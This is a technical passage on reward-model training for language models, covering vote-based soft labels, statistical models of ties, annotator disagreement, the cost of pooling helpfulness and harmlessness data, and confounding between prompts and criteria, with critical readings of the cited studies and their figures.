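Cho and colleagues tested the vote targets in direct preference optimisation on SHP, measuring each model's win rate against the same model before preference training. On one set of instructions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had a win rate of 32.7% with ordinary labels and 55.4% with vote targets. A method that assumes 30% of all labels are wrong, whatever the votes, reached 52.1%, so most of the gain came from softening the labels and only about three points from using the vote counts. With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the vote targets raised the win rate from 55.9% to 57.1%, a difference within sampling error.

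Other conversions are more arbitrary. jasonyux's *SHP_reformatted* converts SHP's votes to ratings of up to 10 to match other preference datasets. The winner's rating rises linearly with its votes, from 5 to a maximum of 10 at 78 votes. The loser's rating is the winner's rating minus the ratio of their votes, plus 1. Votes of 8 and 2 become ratings of 5.5 and 2.5, and votes of 200 and 100 become 10 and 9. These ratings look like GPT-4's, but there is no reason for a 9 based on Reddit votes to mean the same as a 9 from GPT-4.

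A single binary label records which response was preferred but not how strongly. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating the preference rate of an evenly split pair to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels. They instead use the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses as a proxy for strength. GPT-4's verdicts on 512 HH-RLHF pairs, each judged twelve times, support this approach. The verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and for more than half of the fifth with the largest.

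They then dropped the pairs with small gaps, retrained, and reported a higher "calibrated accuracy". That measure is the accuracy the model's own probabilities imply, so a filter that makes the model more confident would tend to raise it even if the rankings stayed the same. On a pooled dataset, a threshold on the gap would also filter by source. With the two values of b from earlier, a cut-off at a fitted gap of 1 keeps the annotators' pairs with a true gap of at least 0.5, but only the voters' pairs with a true gap of at least 2.

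### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to drop the pair. Another is to refuse the annotator the option, as HelpSteer2-Preference did so that people would look harder for differences. Two old extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties a probability of their own. In the model of Rao and Kupper, from 1967,

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B)),

P(B wins) has the same form with A and B swapped, and the rest is the probability of a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and ties become more common as it grows. Davidson's model, from 1970, puts the tie in the denominator:

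P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + ν e^((r(A) + r(B))/2)),

and P(tie) is the last term of the denominator divided by the whole.

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that equally good responses tie a third of the time. The table shows their predictions at a gap of 1, and the gap an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn if the developer dropped the ties or if annotators had to pick a winner and broke ties at random.

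| Labellers follow | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap learned, ties dropped | Gap learned, choice forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Forcing a choice shrinks the estimated gap under both models. Dropping ties leaves the gap unchanged under Davidson's model, because the remaining labels still follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but inflates it under Rao and Kupper's. Two datasets from identical Rao-Kupper labellers could therefore have units that differ by almost half, only because one developer dropped ties and the other forbade them.

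Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that when labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model of ties, forcing them to choose shrinks the estimated reward gap by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). That is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. They correct for this by solving for the true gap during training. The gain on HH-RLHF with θ = 5 was modest. The model trained with the correction won 55.8% of decided comparisons against the one trained without it when one model judged, and 53.7% when another did.

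They had no human-labelled ties to test on, so they asked two language models to find ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553. The rate of ties evidently depends on the judge as much as on the responses, so a single θ for the whole pool would be wrong for most of its sources.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary. They give a tie the target probability 0.5 in the soft-label loss, arguing that a reward model needs to capture the general direction of preferences and, unlike a football forecast, does not need to predict ties. With unlimited data, this fits the same gap as forcing a random choice (0.90 in the table), but with less noise in each label. The dispute is about what the score should mean. The right gap is 0.90 if the score should predict the share of people who favour A, counting ties as half, and 1 if it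 should recover the quality that made people choose.

They also object that Rao and Kupper's model would be hard to extend to five levels. Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds provide such an extension, since their model with three levels and thresholds at ± ln θ (±0.69 for θ = 2) is the same as Rao and Kupper's.

In the simulation by Liu, Pan and colleagues, training on some ties improved the models' confidence estimates far more than their ranking of responses. Replacing a quarter of the 32,768 training pairs with ties cut the smaller model's loss against the true preference rates from 1.04 to 0.33. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of at most 0.69. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 76.6% to 76.7%. A model trained only on ties learned nothing useful, because it can fit them all by giving every response the same score.

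### Divided annotators and confident scores

Averaging can make a split look like a tie, because one annotator's "A much better" cancels another's "B much better". Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2 it was 24%. In one of the MultiPref disagreements, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

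The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained didn't reliably give small reward gaps to pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. For a regression model trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, the average gap on new pairs of this kind was 1.34, compared with 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps between a model's scores could identify strong disagreement on MultiPref. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues released with HelpSteer2-Preference had an AUC of 0.400, worse than guessing, so it tended to give divided pairs larger gaps than agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help either. It lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average prediction on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%,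 but the AUC also fell, from 0.458 to 0.438. The model became less confident across all pairs, not mainly on the divided ones.

Labels from a judge model also don't show when annotators disagree. A language model asked to compare the responses in MultiPref named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues propose a distributional model that gives each response's score a spread and applies fixed thresholds to the difference between two scores. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and beyond that as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the annotators' actual shares. On HelpSteer2, a simpler model that predicts the distribution of one-to-five ratings was the best at finding pairs that divided annotators, with an AUC of 0.648, though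 its accuracy was 65.9% against 68.3% for Bradley-Terry. Both distributional models need labels from several people on the same pair. HH-RLHF has only one worker's judgment per pair, so neither model could learn from it which pairs its workers would have disagreed on.

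## What joint training costs, and whether larger models avoid it

Even when every label is on one scale, a single network trained on opposed criteria may do worse on each than separate models would. Defenders of pooling expect any such loss to disappear as models grow, as it nearly did in Bai and colleagues' curves, while supporters of separate models expect some of it to remain. Two studies have measured the loss directly, and their results seem at first to disagree.

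### Five sources in one model

Zeng and colleagues, whose single-source models transferred badly, also trained one model on all five sources. They drew about 40,000 pairs from each source, repeating pairs from the smaller ones, so that no source dominated because of its size. The table compares this pooled model with five single-source models, each tested on the source it was trained on.

| Parameters | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, pooled | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, pooled |
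|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (Pythia) | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| 2.8 billion (Pythia) | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion (Llama 2) | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 13 billion (Llama 2) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

On average, pooling lowers accuracy by about three points for the smallest model and not at all for the largest. But the averages understate the larger models' typical losses. At 13 billion parameters, the pooled model lost 0.6 to 1.6 points on four of the five tests and gained 4.9 on WebGPT, the smallest source, whose 17,000 pairs are probably too few to train a good model alone. The clearest trend is on harmlessness, where the loss shrinks from 4.5 points to 4.1, 2.1 and 0.9 as the models grow. The 0.9-point loss is within sampling error, since the test has only about 2,300 pairs.

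Calibration follows a different pattern. The pooled model's calibration error is about one and a half times that of the separate models at 1.4 billion parameters and twice theirs at 13 billion. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a larger model reduces the harm from mixing preferences. Their evidence on calibration is that the pooled model came closer to their own improved method at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but this happened mainly because the improved method got worse. The gap between the pooled and separate models grew from 0.024 to 0.029, so the conclusion holds for accuracy but not for calibration.

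### Reweighting the sources by their gradients

Zeng and colleagues blame what they call over-rewarding. They treat a score as the sum of a part shared by all sources and a drift specific to particular sources. Training keeps widening the score gap within pairs that are already ranked correctly, which enlarges the drift along with the shared part, and some scores become extreme.

Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward learning (MORE), changes the weight of each source in every batch:

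1. Take 16 pairs from each source.
2. For each source i, compute gᵢ, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the output layer. Using only this layer avoids computing separate gradients for billions of parameters.
3. Find the weights λᵢ, none negative and summing to 1, that minimise the length of the combined gradient, ‖Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ‖².
4. Train the whole network on the weighted loss, Σᵢ λᵢ × lossᵢ.

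Suppose the output layer had only two parameters, and the gradients were (2, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Equal weights would give (0.5, 1). The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with one third of the weight on helpfulness and two thirds on harmlessness. It cancels the first entry, where the gradients conflict, and keeps the second, where they agree.

The rule also reweights sources that don't conflict. If two sources had gradients (1, 1) and (3, 3), the first would get all the weight, although both gradients point in the same direction. MORE therefore favours sources with small gradients, such as those the model already fits. Unlike the method of Driss and colleagues, which sets its weights to suit a chosen target set, MORE has no chosen standard, so the sizes and directions of the gradients become another unstated weighting of values.

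On the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, the 7-billion-parameter model was about as accurate with MORE (72.32%) as with ordinary pooling (72.40%), but its calibration error fell from 0.0284 to 0.0143. The two separate models averaged 0.0153, so MORE removed the calibration damage from pooling on these tests. There was little room for further measurable improvement, because each bin's accuracy is a noisy estimate and even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 on this many pairs. Across all five sources, calibration error fell less, from 0.057 to 0.046 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.056 to 0.050 at 13 billion.

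Zeng and colleagues then used the reward models to tune Alpaca. Alpaca wrote four responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and Alpaca was trained on the picks. GPT-4 preferred the version tuned with MORE in 45% of comparisons and the version tuned with ordinary pooling in 32%, and the rest were ties. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, improved from 16.93 to 11.97 on helpfulness but worsened from 8.69 to 9.96 on harmlessness.

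They take this as evidence that calibration improves the aligned model, but picking the best of four responses depends only on how the scores rank them. Dividing every score by the same constant would change the calibration error and leave every pick unchanged. MORE must have ranked Alpaca's responses differently, in a way that didn't show up on the human-labelled test pairs. A developer might be able to fix the calibration with less compute by dividing the pooled model's scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs. This is a standard correction called temperature scaling, and Zeng and colleagues didn't compare MORE with it.

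Calibration is still worth measuring separately from accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examined existing reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that the well-calibrated ones also tended to be accurate, though the link was imperfect.

### Fifty-four small models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained only on HH-RLHF, using three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and three sizes of the older GPT-2. For each size, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model with three random seeds, for 54 models in total. They tested the models on tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

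Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is retention, the share of test questions the mixed model got right among those that at least one of the two specialist models got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, and they conclude that joint training preserves few of the specialists' abilities.

However, retention needs a baseline. If the specialists and the mixed model were unrelated and all guessed on pairs of responses, the mixed model would be right on half of whatever the specialists got right, so retention would be 0.5 although there was nothing to retain. With four options, as in most of RewardBench 2, it would be 0.25. For unrelated models in general, retention equals the mixed model's accuracy, so that accuracy is the useful baseline.

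| Tests | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Mixed model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks | 51% | 44% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 5 tasks where refusing is right | 10% | 96% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 tasks where answering is right | 92% | 9% | 61% | 0.63 |
| Safety questions in RewardBench 2 | 11% | 70% | 33% | 0.40 |

Retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy in every row. This doesn't prove the models are unrelated, because on the refusal tasks the specialists between them get nearly every question right, which makes retention almost the same as accuracy. Whether or not the models are related, retention adds little to the accuracies, and a value of 0.6 can't show that joint training destroyed 40% of anything.

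The accuracies also give a reason to pool. XSTest includes dangerous prompts, which a model should refuse, and harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The helpfulness model was right on 12% of the dangerous prompts and 91% of the harmless ones, while the harmlessness model was right on 99% of the dangerous prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Each specialist does well on one kind of prompt because it favours the same kind of answer almost everywhere. The mixed model, at 86% and 64%, is the only one of the three that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't compare it with the two specialists combined by a sensible rule, which is the comparison a developer needs.

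They also find that the harmlessness model beats the helpfulness model on LLMBar's trap questions, in which the worse answer looks more impressive, and infer that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness model scored only 18% on the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, where a strong language model's answer is paired with a weak one's. A model that gave lower scores to elaborate, engaging answers would produce both results.

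### Why the mixed model resembles the helpfulness model

The mixed model's accuracy is within three points of the helpfulness model's on 13 of the 17 helpfulness tasks. It also shares the helpfulness model's weaknesses, including accuracy far below chance on most of the trap questions.

The unequal sizes of the two halves may explain part of this. The training set had 161,000 pairs, about as many as all of HH-RLHF, so nearly three quarters of them probably came from the helpfulness half. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed model didn't follow the helpfulness model on the refusal tasks, where it scored 66% and the helpfulness model scored 10%.

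Whether a prompt reveals its criterion explains more of the results than dataset size does. AlpacaEval's requests resemble the helpfulness half, so a mixed model would apply that half's standard to them whatever the proportions. The refusal tasks also fit this explanation. The mixed model favoured refusing 87% of offensive requests but only 42% of dangerous ones, presumably because a dangerous request often reads like an ordinary request for help. Dataset size probably matters most for such ambiguous prompts, as the log-odds formula predicts. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no balanced mixture, so their results can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of the prompts. Zeng and colleagues balanced their sources, and their small models still lost accuracy.

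### Neurons that both criteria use

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's kind of data. The sets from the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons as a percentage of all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. However, all three models started from the same pretrained network, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that were already highly active before preference training.

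They then set chosen neurons to zero in the mixed model and measured the change in accuracy.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness model only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness model only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, although an overlap of one half also makes that group about twice as large as either of the others. Removing a specialist's neurons from the specialist itself lowered its accuracy on its own criterion (by 12 points for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness) and raised it on the opposite one. Tanwar and Atanasova read this as a sign that the neurons suppress the opposite criterion, but damage to the model alone could have the same effect. The harmlessness model dropped from 99% to 71% on XSTest's dangerous prompts and rose from 6% to 33% on its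 harmless ones, so both scores moved towards the 50% expected from guessing.

Their patching experiment is better evidence of conflict. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the averages were close, at −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones. The shared neurons seem to carry opposed information about when to refuse. That doesn't establish that the sharing caused the loss of accuracy, because a network that had learned both standards perfectly and chose between them by the prompt might show the same pattern.

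### Which disagreements are real

The two studies mostly agree on accuracy when their tests match. On HH-RLHF validation pairs, the mixed SmolLM2 models fell short of the average of their two specialists by 6.1 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. Zeng and colleagues also found that the loss shrank with size, but here the models were smaller. The GPT-2 shortfalls were 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points, but the largest GPT-2 gave unstable results across seeds. Parameter count is also a crude measure of capacity. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 helpfulness model reached 74.5%, while Zeng and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reached 68.1% on its helpfulness test, though the training settings differed.

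Tanwar and Atanasova found their large shortfalls on outside benchmarks, which Zeng and colleagues didn't use. Some of those shortfalls come from HH-RLHF's labels rather than from mixing them, since the model trained only on helpfulness fails the same trap questions.

The studies also appear to disagree about confidence. Tanwar and Atanasova report that mixed models give smaller score gaps than specialists, which they say weakens calibration, while Zeng and colleagues report gaps that are too large. But Tanwar and Atanasova didn't measure calibration error, and a less accurate model should have smaller gaps. Pooling also shrank the most extreme gaps in Zeng and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models. The pooled model's most extreme gaps exceeded the specialist's only at 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness.

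The cause of the loss is still disputed. Small networks may lack the capacity to learn two standards, in which case a large enough network should lose nothing. The standards may instead interfere wherever they share neurons, and some loss could then persist at any size. Neither study includes a model large enough to show which explanation is right.

### Evidence above 13 billion parameters

The nearest test is in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also from the Qwen team. It trained separate reward models on each of three datasets, at 7 and 72 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback each follow one convention, while the RLHFlow collection is a pool of datasets. The scores below are adjusted for differences in length and formatting.

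| Training data | RMB harmlessness, 7B | RMB harmlessness, 72B | RM-Bench maths, 7B | RM-Bench maths, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 72.7% | 69.4% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 69.7% | 69.6% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 62.9% | 60.5% | 76.6% | 87.8% |

The pool gave the best results on mathematics, and a network ten times larger improved them by 11 points. On RMB's harmlessness questions, the pool gave the worst results at both sizes, and the larger network didn't help. The harmlessness results are a warning sign, but they don't prove that pooling was at fault, because the datasets differ in size and content as well as in how many conventions they mix. The RLHFlow models also did about as well as the others on RewardBench's safety questions.

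In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparison pairs, drawn from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. More data steadily improved the 72-billion-parameter model on tests with right answers. It helped no model on three tests of subjective preference, and without a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did no better on those tests than the 7-billion-parameter one. They suspect that the forum's voters and the tests' labellers had different preferences, for instance perhaps one group favouring brevity and the other detail. A larger model can learn the preferences in its training data more exactly, but this doesn't help when the test's labellers have different ones.

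Other results above 13 billion parameters are consistent with this, but none isolates the effect of mixing criteria. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. For every starting model, training on two data sources together gave a better average score than training on either alone. Their released 70-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-billion one on factual questions (81.3% against 74.3%) but slightly lower on safety (88.4% against 89.6%). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports only marginal gains for single-score models scaled up to 70 billion parameters. Cleaner labels seem to help more than larger models. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 290,000 of their filtered pairs, and it beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

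A decisive experiment would train a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a pooled model at several sizes from one family, say 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each criterion would supply the same number of pairs at every size, and each model would need several seeds. The researchers would apply temperature scaling to every model's scores before comparing calibration. The losses in dispute are about one point, so the test sets would also need to be large. If two models rank 15% of pairs differently, the standard error of their accuracy difference is 0.8 points with 2,300 test pairs and 0.4 with 10,000.

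The experiment should cover two kinds of data. In HH-RLHF the prompt usually reveals the criterion, so a loss from joint training that vanishes by 72 billion parameters would mean that small models lacked capacity, and one that levels off above zero would support the interference explanation. In PKU-SafeRLHF each pair has a label for each criterion, so the input gives no clue to which one applies. If the two labels favour different responses on a share c of the pairs, a single score can match at most 1 − c/2 of all the labels. With c at 30%, the limit is 85% for a network of any size.

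## Whether tags and heads still work on prompts from another source

A model with tags or separate heads can fit opposite labels without learning the criteria behind them. In HH-RLHF, a model can usually infer the criterion from the prompt, so it could ignore the tag and still do well on held-out pairs. This matters when a developer wants a harmlessness score for an ordinary request or a helpfulness score for a dangerous one. Any rule that subtracts a penalty from a reward needs both scores for every response.

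### Confounding and overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem. In a drug trial, researchers see how a patient fares either with the drug or without it, and have to estimate the other outcome. Here the prompt and its two responses correspond to the drug, and the label corresponds to the outcome. The reward model has to predict the label a person would have given to texts that person never saw.

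Researchers who assign prompts to labellers at random can make that prediction fairly safely. In many preference datasets, however, labellers write their own prompts, so something about the labeller can confound the data by affecting both the prompts and the verdicts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model could learn to favour jargon for niche questions, although a patient with the same question would want plain language. In HH-RLHF the confounder is the criterion, which affected both what workers typed and which response won.

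The usual remedy is to record the confounder and predict the label separately for each of its values, as a tag or a head does. This works only with overlap, which for a criterion c means

0 < P(prompt, responses | c) < 1

for every prompt and pair of responses. No dataset can satisfy this literally, because most possible texts never appear in it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap only in the features that affect preferences, such as topic, tone and correctness. Harmlessness labellers need not have seen a particular recipe question, but they must have judged something like it. Otherwise the tag names a criterion that nobody has applied to such prompts.

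These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments can sometimes make up for missing overlap, which might help a large pool of datasets, but they leave that case to future work.

### Loosening the link in HH-RLHF

To test the idea, they used the version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-3.5 had relabelled a random half of the pairs under the opposite criterion. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, half for each criterion, and varied

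ρ = P(the criterion matches the prompt's original collection)

from 0.5 to 1. At ρ = 1 the criterion follows from the prompt, as in Anthropic's data. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt gives no clue to it.

All three of their models use the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to embed the prompt and response. Each model has information about which criterion applies but not about which collection the prompt came from.

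- The tag model adds the criterion, coded as 0 or 1, to the embedding and passes both through a small network that returns a score.
- The two-headed model first compresses the embedding into 512 numbers, z, and then passes z to the head for the criterion in question.
- The adversarial model has the same two heads and an extra network, the adversary, that tries to guess the criterion from z.

The adversarial model's objective is

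min (network and heads) max (adversary) of L_R − λ L_adv, with λ = 1.

L_R is the Bradley-Terry loss, and L_adv is the negative logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the true criterion. Training adjusts the adversary to lower L_adv and the shared network to raise it. If the adversary gives the true criterion a probability of 90%, L_adv is 0.105. If z hides the criterion completely, the adversary can do no better than 50%, and L_adv is 0.693. Hiding the criterion improves the shared network's objective by the difference, 0.588, so training favours hiding it unless the Bradley-Terry loss rises by more than that. The aim is to remove the information that a prompt is a provocation and keep whatever else predicts the label.

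The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs. A pair is matched if its criterion is the one its collection originally used.

| ρ in training | Tag, mismatched | Two heads, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Tag, matched | Two heads, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
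| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, prompt type and criterion are the same variable, so no training pair can show which of the two matters. In this case all three models fall below 55% on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model, the most elaborate, does worst.

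The matched test does not reveal this problem. The two-headed and adversarial models have their best matched scores at ρ = 1, so a developer who relied on ordinary held-out accuracy would see no reason to collect mismatched labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already reported the problem in robotics. Its reward models, trained on 52,326 comparisons, predicted held-out preferences accurately but produced robots that did badly at the real task. In a feeding task, the learned reward favoured a small signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of a small distance, so a spoon well past the mouth could score better than one at the mouth.

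A few mismatched training pairs help the adversarial model a good deal. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.9 replaces 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs with mismatched ones, which raises the adversarial model's accuracy on the mismatched test by 5.4 points but the tag model's by only 1.0. The adversarial model's average accuracy over the matched and mismatched tests is 61.0% at ρ = 1, 63.7% at 0.9, 64.6% at 0.8 and about 65% at every lower setting, so most of the benefit comes from replacing the first fifth of the pairs.

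Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit the heads with making the model more robust to the link between prompts and criteria. Their results support this claim less well than they support the adversarial term. On mismatched pairs, the heads lead the tag by 2.9 points at ρ = 0.5, where prompts and criteria are not linked. The lead shrinks to 0.4 at ρ = 0.9, and at ρ = 1 the tag leads. The heads also lead on matched pairs throughout, so they seem to be a better model in general. The adversarial term's advantage over plain heads grows with the link, from 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 to 2.7 at 0.8 and 2.6 at 0.9.

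The tag was also weak because it was a single number fed to the small network after Llama 3 had processed the text. Unlike InternLM2's system prompts, it could not affect how the language model processed the response. The experiment is good evidence that neither tags nor heads can replace overlap, but it is poor evidence that heads work better than a tag written in words.

### How much of the drop is real

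An accuracy of 53.5% looks like guessing, but a model that had learned to recognise prompt types and nothing else could also produce it. Suppose a model ignores the requested criterion, applies the prompt's usual one with accuracy a, and the two criteria disagree on a share c of pairs. If its errors are unrelated to the disagreements, its accuracy on mismatched labels is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

With a = 68.4% and c = 40%, that is 53.7%. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by scoring the model's choices on the same pairs against labels for both criteria. A model that guesses would do badly against both sets of labels, while one that follows the prompt type would do well against the labels for the prompt's usual criterion.

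Anthropic's workers labeled the matched pairs, while GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched labels, so the judge changes along with the criterion. GPT-3.5 often disagreed with the workers even under their own criterion. Some of the drop at ρ = 1 may therefore reflect an unfamiliar judge, and some of the recovery may come from learning GPT-3.5's labeling patterns. Siththaranjan and colleagues also included "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses among the examples of harm in their instructions to GPT-3.5. On a recipe request, where little else could be harmful, the harmlessness label may largely repeat the helpfulness one.

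The study covers two criteria from one dataset, and its small networks on frozen embeddings never reach 70% on matched pairs. Fully fine-tuned models might apply a criterion to new prompts better, or they might identify the prompt type even more reliably.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

Overlap can also be thin, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's UltraFeedback experiment. The formula that set the labels gave instruction following three times the weight of truthfulness. Each of the four training sets had 15,000 pairs of responses, selected to give a fixed correlation between the difference in their instruction-following ratings and the difference in their truthfulness ratings. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs on which the two ratings favoured different responses.

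| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where ratings conflict | Expected share of conflicts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column uses their formula for the share of conflicts between normally distributed ratings, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ now means the correlation. At the published dataset's correlation of 0.63, the formula gives about 28%. When both ratings favour the same response, every weighting of them gives the same label, so the model can learn that instruction following counts three times as much only from the conflicting pairs. As those pairs become scarce, the gap between the two tests grows from 4.8 points to 9.8.

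Unlimited data would solve this problem, because a correlation below 1 always leaves some conflicting pairs. In HH-RLHF at ρ = 1, however, more pairs of the same kind would still leave the criterion tied to the prompt. Heads trained on ratings can have a similar problem. If truthful answers usually follow instructions too, a truthfulness head can do well by measuring mainly whether the response follows instructions.

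### Criteria written out in sentences

A written criterion can be as redundant as a tag. Preference Bench, a public test set written by GPT-4, gives a criterion for every pair of responses, but Pitis and colleagues found that judges hardly needed it. Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on similar data, chose the right response in 95.0% of pairs without the criterion and 95.1% with it. Pitis and colleagues then told the judges to rate at random, which should lower agreement with the original labels to 50%, and in a separate test to prefer bad answers, which should lower it much further.

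| Judge | Original criterion | "Rate at random" | "Prefer bad answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2, 7B | 95.1% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| CARM, 7B | 91.9% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.0% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

Prometheus-2 was trained on examples where the criterion rarely changed the answer, and the new instructions had little effect on its judgments. CARM was trained on preference reversals, which provide overlap by design. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what we would expect from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results.

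*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark with overlap built in. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 prompts per item. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 70.0%, and an older Skywork model of the same size averaged 64.7%. The paraphrases test whether small changes in wording alter the verdict, a question Yu and colleagues left open for their principle-following model. The benchmark's conflicts concern style, though, so it provides little evidence about conflicts between helpfulness and harm.

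Asking a model to judge several criteria in turn doesn't guarantee separate judgments either. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* warns that a reward model may write sensible criteria, pick response A overall, and then mark A as the winner on every criterion. The paper proposes adding a second model that sees one criterion at a time and names a winner or a tie. During training, the reward model gets a higher reward when its verdicts agree with the second model's. This helps only if the second model can apply a criterion to unfamiliar prompts.

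Heads transfer more easily when the criteria agree. Zhang and colleagues' joint model, which has Bradley-Terry and attribute heads on one network, scored 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark from outside the training data. The next best method scored 79.6%. The benchmark has only about 220 questions, so the lead is roughly eight questions.

### The same gap in separate models

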